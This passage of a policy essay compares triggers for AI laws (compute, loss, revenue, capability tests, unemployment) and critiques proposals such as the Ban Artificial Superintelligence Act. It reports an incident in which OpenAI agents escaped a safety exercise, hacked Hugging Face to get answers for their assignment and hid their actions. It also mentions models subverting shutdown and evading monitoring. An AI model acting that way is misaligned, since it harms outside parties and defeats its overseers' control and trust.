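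Outsiders also have trouble checking how much computing power went into training a model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that people often overestimate the figure for its models, according to 机器之心. Someone replying to backslashN's post, for example, had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a series of Opus models, but now thinks they were below 10²⁶. A regulator without the power to inspect a developer's records has to rely on the figure the developer reports.

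### Measuring the model instead

One alternative is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. A law could also use such a limit, because a developer can measure loss before the later stages of training, when some dangerous abilities may appear.

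Kaplan objects that loss ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a combined index of benchmarks, while its o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse by adjusting the end of pretraining, without harming the finished product. To lower a score on a broad index of abilities, the developer would have to make the product worse or hide what it can do. Kaplan therefore wants to combine loss with such an index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would track capability more closely than a count of operations does, but a developer could no longer tell before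 training whether the law would apply.

### Small companies with capable models

A revenue test is useful for deciding which developers can afford the paperwork a law requires. The table applies the laws to four hypothetical developers, assuming that all of them sell their models in the EU, California and New York and that none has trained a larger model before.

| Developer | Operations | Revenue last year | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act |
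|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, large model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | All duties | Systemic risk presumed |
| Large company, efficient model | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | None | Systemic risk presumed |
| New company, large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | Basic duties | Systemic risk presumed |
| Small company, very efficient model | 8 × 10²⁴ | $20 million | None | General duties, unless the Commission designates the model |

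Even if the new company had raised billions of dollars from investors and built the most capable model in the world, neither state law would require it to publish a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks. Because both laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, it could start selling in January 2027, earn $2 billion by December and remain exempt from those duties until 2028.

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law replaced this with California's revenue test. The original test would have covered a company that spent this much but had too little revenue to meet California's test. Spending is the better guide, since a company that can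 spend $100 million on training can presumably pay for a safety assessment.

A cost test covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. At the prices above, 10²⁶ operations cost $139 million. At half those prices, they would cost about $69 million, and SB 1047 would no longer have covered the model. The bill required a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, so cheaper chips would have exempted more and more developers. A cost test that can trigger duties by itself also covers fewer models as prices fall, but it cannot exempt a model that exceeds the compute threshold.

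Developers have little reason to manipulate these numbers while the duties are light. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a law used the same threshold to require permission to release a model, a company could save months by stopping training just below it, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

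### Laws and bills that name AGI or superintelligence

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026, to study how AI might develop, including towards AGI, and plan how to use and control such systems. This deadline applied whether or not anyone had built AGI. A vague term does little harm in an instruction to study something, because nobody's rights depend on whether AGI has been built.

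The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put far more weight on its definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026, before releasing the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. It has not become law. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI system is superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions:

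- It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, mental abilities at least equal to people's across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill also targets "precursor" traits, for which the sponsors give examples such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency had rules and a review process. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

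Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The first condition supports that criticism because it requires AI only to match people, without specifying which people, and "a broad range" is less than OpenAI's "most". GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most tasks in GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office described a higher threshold, "AI systems that surpass human intelligence", but a court would apply the text of the law.

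The sponsors may intend the precursor traits to cover existing systems. Casar says that AI companies have already built models too powerful to control properly. Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. If a system has already done that, a law that covered only future systems would miss the danger the sponsors describe.

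That argument supports a ban on uncontrollable AI better than it supports the bill's first condition. An AI system could do office work as well as a professional and still shut down when told to. The summary provides for removing dangerous abilities, but for superintelligence it mentions only destruction, so the broad definition could lead to destroying a useful and obedient system. The sponsors could avoid this by dropping human-level performance from the definition and defining banned systems by the abilities that make them hard to control.

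The penalties are another reason to define triggers precisely. Under the rule for early and late triggers, someone who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic should accept many false alarms. That justifies an early safety review or a temporary pause, but not imprisoning an engineer because a model turned out to be easier to modify than she thought. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would at least prohibit an activity that people can recognise while they are doing it.

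### Limits on dangerous capabilities

Microsoft had once accepted AGI as a condition in its most important contract, but on December 8, 2026, it proposed a different approach for legislation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would also limit AI that does AI research, and tighten the limits as the AI became more capable and worked with less human direction. They could begin by demanding information or extra safeguards and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power.

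Microsoft's proposed safety law would let officials halt releases by the middle of 2027 and would bar companies from AI built to break encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). Cloud providers would also have to know who was using their AI models (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). Microsoft is a large cloud provider and could absorb the cost of these checks more easily than a small one, which Congress should consider when it writes the details.

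Testing for named dangers avoids the worst fault of the Sanders and Casar definition, because an AI system would not count as dangerous just for writing good legal briefs. It could also identify a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But officials can't test every model, so someone still has to decide which ones to test. Microsoft's executive summary refers to "frontier-defining models" without giving a number.

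A relative standard like this one also has a gap, because it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. If the best model in the world can help design a pathogen, and five better models come out during the next year, it no longer defines the frontier but is as dangerous as before. A workable law could use low thresholds for compute or spending to select models for an inexpensive first test, and use the results to decide which need a full one. Officials should also be able to add a model that falls below the thresholds, as the European Commission can.

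Three bills in Congress take a similar approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, like MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations to do the testing, but would set no binding federal safety standards.
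- The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies, and would let officials limit how fast a developer's AI improves or how much human oversight it gives up.

SAFE is the closest to Microsoft's proposal because it covers AI research before a product exists. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so even a correct trigger could miss several generations of models.

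Anthropic's draft bill used a trigger based on harm. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This trigger describes the danger directly, but officials would have to prove the risk to a judge before any harm occurred. The word "imminent" makes that harder, because a model might make an attack much more likely over the next three years without making one likely next week. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it already is to stop a dangerous release.

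### Unemployment as a trigger

Laws meant to help people who lose their jobs are different, because a labour measure directly measures the harm they address. Unemployment benefits, for example, can depend on unemployment without any test of what AI can do.

The United States already has such a trigger. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a federal and state programme called Extended Benefits adds up to 13 weeks when unemployment in a state is high. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. Extended Benefits start when this rate, averaged over 13 weeks, meets both of these conditions:

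- It is at least 5 percent.
- It is at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

States can add other triggers, including one based on the total unemployment rate, which also counts people who are looking for work but not claiming benefits. The three-month average of this rate must be at least 6.5 percent, and at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. At 8 percent, the extension can grow from 13 to 20 weeks.

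These rules suit recessions, in which unemployment rises quickly and later falls. They would work badly if AI caused a lasting rise, for example if a state's insured unemployment rate had been 3 percent for years, then jumped to 5.5 percent and stayed there.

| Year after the jump | Rate | Average of previous two years | Ratio | Extended Benefits under the basic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 3.0% | 183% | On |
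| Second | 5.5% | 4.25% | 129% | On |
| Third | 5.5% | 5.5% | 100% | Off |

As many people are claiming benefits in the third year as in the first, but the extra weeks stop because the insured rate is no longer far enough above that of earlier years. A slow rise can also fail the test, because the insured rate has to grow by about 13 percent a year to keep the ratio at 120 percent. If it went from 5 to 5.5 to 6 percent, the ratio in the last year would be only 114 percent. Some states avoid this problem with an optional trigger that ignores earlier years once the insured rate reaches 6 percent.

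The insured unemployment rate also leaves out some of the people AI is most likely to affect first. It does not count graduates who cannot find a first job, since they usually do not qualify for benefits, or people who have used up 26 weeks of regular benefits. If AI mainly reduced entry-level hiring, as early studies suggest it may, the total unemployment rate or the employment rate of young people would be a better trigger.

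### Proposals for AI and job loss

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes something similar to Extended Benefits. Support would increase automatically when measures of displacement passed preset thresholds, and the increases would end as conditions improved. The added support could include larger unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a new job at lower pay.

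An automatic trigger would avoid the months Congress often takes to agree on emergency help. But "displacement" could mean all job losses or only those caused by AI. A threshold for all job losses could use existing statistics, but there is hardly any data on losses caused by AI.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI, and how many they had hired, retrained or decided not to replace. Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has asked employers whether automation was a cause. Early press counts found no employer that had said yes, but nobody checks the answers, so they establish little.

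Tax proposals differ in what they tax. Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that the government might take about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model. A tax on AI revenue is much easier to collect than a robot tax, since companies already record their sales. It also taxes AI that helps people do their jobs as heavily as AI that replaces them. The Windfall Clause is even further removed from whether AI replaces workers, since it depends only on profit.

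### Attributing a lost job to AI

People who agree on the facts can still attribute different numbers of the same layoffs to AI. Suppose Birch, the insurer from the earlier example, has 100 claims handlers who each settle ten claims a day. An AI system doubles the number of claims each handler can settle. In the same year Birch loses customers, and claims fall from 1,000 a day to 600. Birch now needs only 30 handlers, so 70 lose their jobs.

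If Birch had adopted AI and kept its customers, it would have needed 50 handlers, so AI seems to account for 50 of the lost jobs and the loss of customers for the other 20. But if Birch had lost the customers without adopting AI, it would have needed 60 handlers. By that count, the loss of customers accounts for 40 jobs and AI for only 30. Both calculations are valid, but a tax of $20,000 for each job lost to AI would come to $1 million by the first method and $600,000 by the second. A law would have to specify the method, and averaging the two counts, which gives 40 jobs, is about as good as any.

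Other cases are harder because the employer may not know that AI was the cause:

- A rival insurer without AI loses customers to a cheaper competitor that uses it. The rival lays off staff and truthfully blames falling sales.
- A company stops replacing people who leave because AI can do their work. Nobody loses a job, but there are fewer jobs for new applicants.
- A company dismisses staff to save money for AI chips. AI is the reason for the layoffs, although it does not do the work of the people who left.

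American law has dealt with a similar problem in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave extra benefits and training to people who lost their jobs because of imports, until it stopped taking new applications in 2022. The Labor Department investigated each group of workers and had to find that imports had "contributed importantly" to the losses, but not that they were the largest cause. This is a sensible standard for AI too, since it avoids dividing each layoff into exact shares, but it would be harder to apply. Trade investigators could compare a factory's sales with customs records and ask its customers what they had bought instead. There are no equivalent records of AI use, and most of the evidence about how a company uses AI belongs to the company.

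### How firms could relabel layoffs

Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs relies on the companies' own explanations. Investors may react better to news that a company is adopting AI than to news that it hired too many people or is losing sales. But a company worried about public anger might call the same layoffs a reorganisation. A law that depended on these explanations would give companies stronger reasons to choose one label or the other.

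| What happens when AI causes a layoff | Label that suits the employer |
|---|---|
| The employer pays a tax for each job | Falling sales or reorganisation |
| The worker gets extra benefits from public funds | AI |
| The employer has to report it publicly | Depends on whether investors' approval outweighs the bad publicity |

The second row is easy to overlook. American employers usually pay higher unemployment tax after their former staff claim benefits. If a public fund paid instead whenever AI was to blame, the employer and the worker would both gain by blaming AI, and nobody involved would have a reason to correct the record. A tax on job losses caused by AI would instead give employers a reason to deny AI's role. They could also avoid the tax by waiting for people to leave, or by closing a department and hiring a contractor that uses AI.

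Audits could catch some false labels. An inspector could check whether a company that blamed AI had bought any, and whether each remaining employee was handling more work. These checks would not settle a case like Birch's, where both causes are real.

Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by separating the benefit from the tax. Benefits could depend on unemployment, whatever its cause, and a tax on AI revenue or profits could fund them. The programme would be more expensive because it would also help people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, but they need the money just as much.

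## Whether economic definitions react too late

Unemployment figures suit unemployment benefits, but they would be a poor trigger for protecting hospitals from AI cyberattacks, since an attack can happen while employment, profits and growth all look normal. The general argument that economic definitions of AGI react too late has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some severe harms require only that a capable system exists and that someone can use it. It does not have to be in wide use.
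2. Economic measures change only after many people or firms have adopted the system.
3. Such a harm can therefore come before the economic measure reaches its threshold, and a trigger set on that measure would be too late to prevent it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only that the harm *can* come first. The second premise is true of definitions based on profit, revenue, growth or the actual replacement of workers, but not of the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which depends on ability rather than use. The Charter's definition can still be late because it covers "most" economically valuable work, and a system that can break into computers is dangerous long before it can also do the work of accountants and nurses.

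### Harm without wide use

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because its hacking ability had improved sharply. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software. Anthropic had just ended a quarter with an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, so a trigger based on its profits would not have been met. The restriction does not prove that a general release would have caused severe harm. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

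In July, the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a safety exercise caused actual harm by hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The damage was far from catastrophic, but it did not depend on any sales, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on some cryptographic algorithms, though none of the attacks affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Neither company had sold access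 to these models, so nobody could have learned of these capabilities from revenue or adoption figures.

The cryptography case also shows why a trigger may have to fire well before the harm. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If an attack becomes possible at time *H* and repairs take *R* months, the trigger has to fire by *H* − *R* for the repairs to be finished in time. If repairs take seven months and start only when an economic measure reacts, a year after the attack becomes possible, systems remain exposed for 19 months.

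AI can speed up AI research even if all its users work for one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the 1.9 figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, so a possible cause of harm has appeared early, but the harm itself may never follow.

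The phrase "someone can use it" is the weak point of the first premise. A model that stays inside a laboratory can hurt outsiders only if it escapes, if someone steals or misuses it, or if another developer builds one like it. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI cyberattacks, because AI was making hacking cheaper and more accessible (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). That danger depends on AI spreading to attackers, whose use of it will not show up as productivity growth. The first premise therefore holds for hacking and codebreaking if it refers to access to a model and not just to the model's existence.

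### How much changes in twelve months

METR's time horizons show how far AI can advance while an economic measure catches up. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the AI six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

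1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *m* months they grow by a factor of

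2^(*m* / 3.6),

which is about 10 when *m* is 12. A statistic that arrives 12 months late therefore describes systems whose time horizon was about one tenth of the current one.

Economic data could plausibly lag a model's release by a year, though the delay isn't fixed. Suppose firms start using a model eight months after its release, a survey covers the following three months, and the statistics office needs another month to publish. The results then appear a year after the release. Unemployment figures come out faster, but they will also be late if employers take a year to act on what AI can do.

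The figure of one tenth assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, but METR's estimates have varied. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three doubling times for different periods. Changing the set of tasks also shortened the estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The table shows how much horizons would grow under each estimate.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 12 months |
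|---|---|---|---|
| January estimate, models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| January estimate, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 times | 6.9 times |
| November update | 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| January estimate, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.6 times | 17 times |

A direct comparison gives a factor smaller than 10. In January METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Faisal reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week would be 7.5 times as long. One tenth is only a rough estimate of the gap, because the confidence interval alone allows a factor of about 3 to 14 and the two measurements used different tasks.

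In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Such errors matter less here because the calculation compares two horizons, and an error that inflates both equally cancels out. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10 percent, horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 in a year. The doubling time could be further off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

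The calculation also treats every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same advance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that these increases differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes. Current horizons are well above that range, so a tenfold increase now is probably a large advance.

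The most doubtful assumption is that time horizons reflect the ability that matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with those the same models achieved on work inside OpenAI and Google, using figures the companies published. At an 80 percent success rate, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also discusses objections, such as that some of the real tasks were impossible, which would make AI look worse than it is.

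But Naam's result may strengthen the argument that economic triggers react too late. The results of hacking and codebreaking, like those of METR's tasks, are easier to check than those of office work. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and mathematicians can check a proposed weakness in a cipher. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models by trial and reward. AI's dangerous skills could therefore improve at the pace METR found, while its ability to do the paid work that economic measures record improves at the slower pace Naam found.

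### The case for waiting for economic effects

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that people should watch mainly for a sudden arrival of capable AI. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that many risks also depend on how people deploy AI, which gives society time to respond. They prefer defences outside the model, such as better email filters against fraud, to attempts to build a model that nobody can misuse.

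In a second essay that year, on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they wrote that AGI "does not represent a discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems". They argued that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would be "not an actionable event", whatever definition it used. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), they believe meaningful effects depend on long-term diffusion, not sudden breakthroughs.

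They are probably right that AGI is a poor milestone, but this does not justify economic triggers for safety rules. If nothing special happens at AGI, a safety rule should not wait for AGI under any definition. Their point about deployment is stronger. A flawed hiring program or medical tool does more harm as more people use it, so adoption is reasonable to measure. Adoption is a much less useful measure of the risk from an attack that needs only one capable model and one attacker.

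Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that defenders have AI too. The cryptography findings partly support this point, since the people who found the weaknesses reported them and started repairs. But they found the weaknesses by testing models before release. Defences outside the model also take time to build, and an economic measure would not have provided that time.

Another reason to prefer economic measures is that paid work is harder to fake than a test. A customer who pays for a finished project has a reason to check it, while a developer can train a model on questions similar to those in a benchmark. Naam's comparison is good evidence that test results can look far better than performance at work. Money thresholds still have accounting problems, but it would be hard to fake a large number of customers who stay satisfied over time.

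That protects against a system passing when it should fail. For a safety trigger, the more serious error is a system failing when it should pass, and economic measures are very easy to manipulate in that direction. A developer can keep revenue from its most dangerous model at zero by not selling it. This can happen without any intent to evade the trigger, since a company that holds a model back for safety reasons also earns no revenue from it.

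Economic measures may react soon enough for harms that are themselves economic changes, such as job loss. If extra unemployment benefits start late, a government can backdate the payments. A late start is harder to make up for with retraining, which takes months to organise, so a government should set up those programmes while the effects on employment are still small.

### When tests of ability are late

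Like an economic definition of AGI, a test of general ability can react too late, because a narrow skill such as Mythos Preview's hacking can become dangerous first. OpenAI avoided this delay by rating GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills separately, without having to settle whether the model was AGI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, before the release, OpenAI said only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

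Testing can also come after a developer has started using a model internally. METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models came out on November 5, nearly four months later. METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have roughly doubled between the two dates. That is much better than a delay in which they grow tenfold, but Anthropic could have used the models for research throughout.

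Public measurements leave out unreleased models. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, skips some releases, and needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

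Some abilities are hard to test at any time. To automate AI research fully, AI would need judgement, for example about which experiments are worth running. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict when AI will become good at them, so a trigger that depended on such judgement could easily fire late.

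### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to measure a model's ability before it is adopted, and preferably before its developer uses it internally. If each evaluation takes two weeks, the developer's own staff have to wait that long for every new model. The tests are also expensive to build. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, a tester would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, or $640,000 at $200 an hour, and the tasks may soon be too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

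Early tests also produce false alarms, because a model can pass a controlled test but fail in messier conditions. They are therefore better suited to triggering minor, reversible measures, such as a month of extra security checks, than a ban.

Another option is to measure AI use inside laboratories. Developers could report how much computing power AI agents use for research, how fast models are improving, and what share of the research AI leads, which Anthropic has estimated for Claude. These reports would detect AI-driven research without waiting for customers to adopt the resulting systems. A developer could still relabel tasks or run the work at an affiliate, so outsiders would need to inspect its records.

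METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. A similar inspection every quarter at five developers would need roughly a dozen full-time assessors, a small expense for companies of this size. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. A law could give the full evidence to a regulator, but the public would then have to trust the regulator, and each additional copy of a laboratory's methods would increase the risk of theft.

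Lawmakers and companies could also use different triggers for different harms, instead of waiting for AGI or using one measure for all of them.

| Harm | Suitable measure | When the trigger can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and codebreaking | Tests of the particular skill | Before internal use |
| AI research moving too fast for people to oversee | Use of AI inside laboratories, and the pace of progress | During internal use |
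| Job loss | Unemployment and hiring | As people lose work |
| Profits concentrated in a few companies | Audited accounts | After the companies earn the money |

More triggers mean more tests and more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of setting off each of eight independent triggers, it has a 34 percent chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). Raising every threshold to prevent this would make the triggers late again. A better solution would be for each trigger to restrict only the skill it tests, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities.

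A list of harms can also be incomplete. Microsoft proposes that legislators give governments authority in advance over dangerous abilities that nobody has listed yet. This would cover abilities that a fixed list misses, but developers could no longer tell from the law alone which models they may build, and officials could use the same power to hold back a harmless model.
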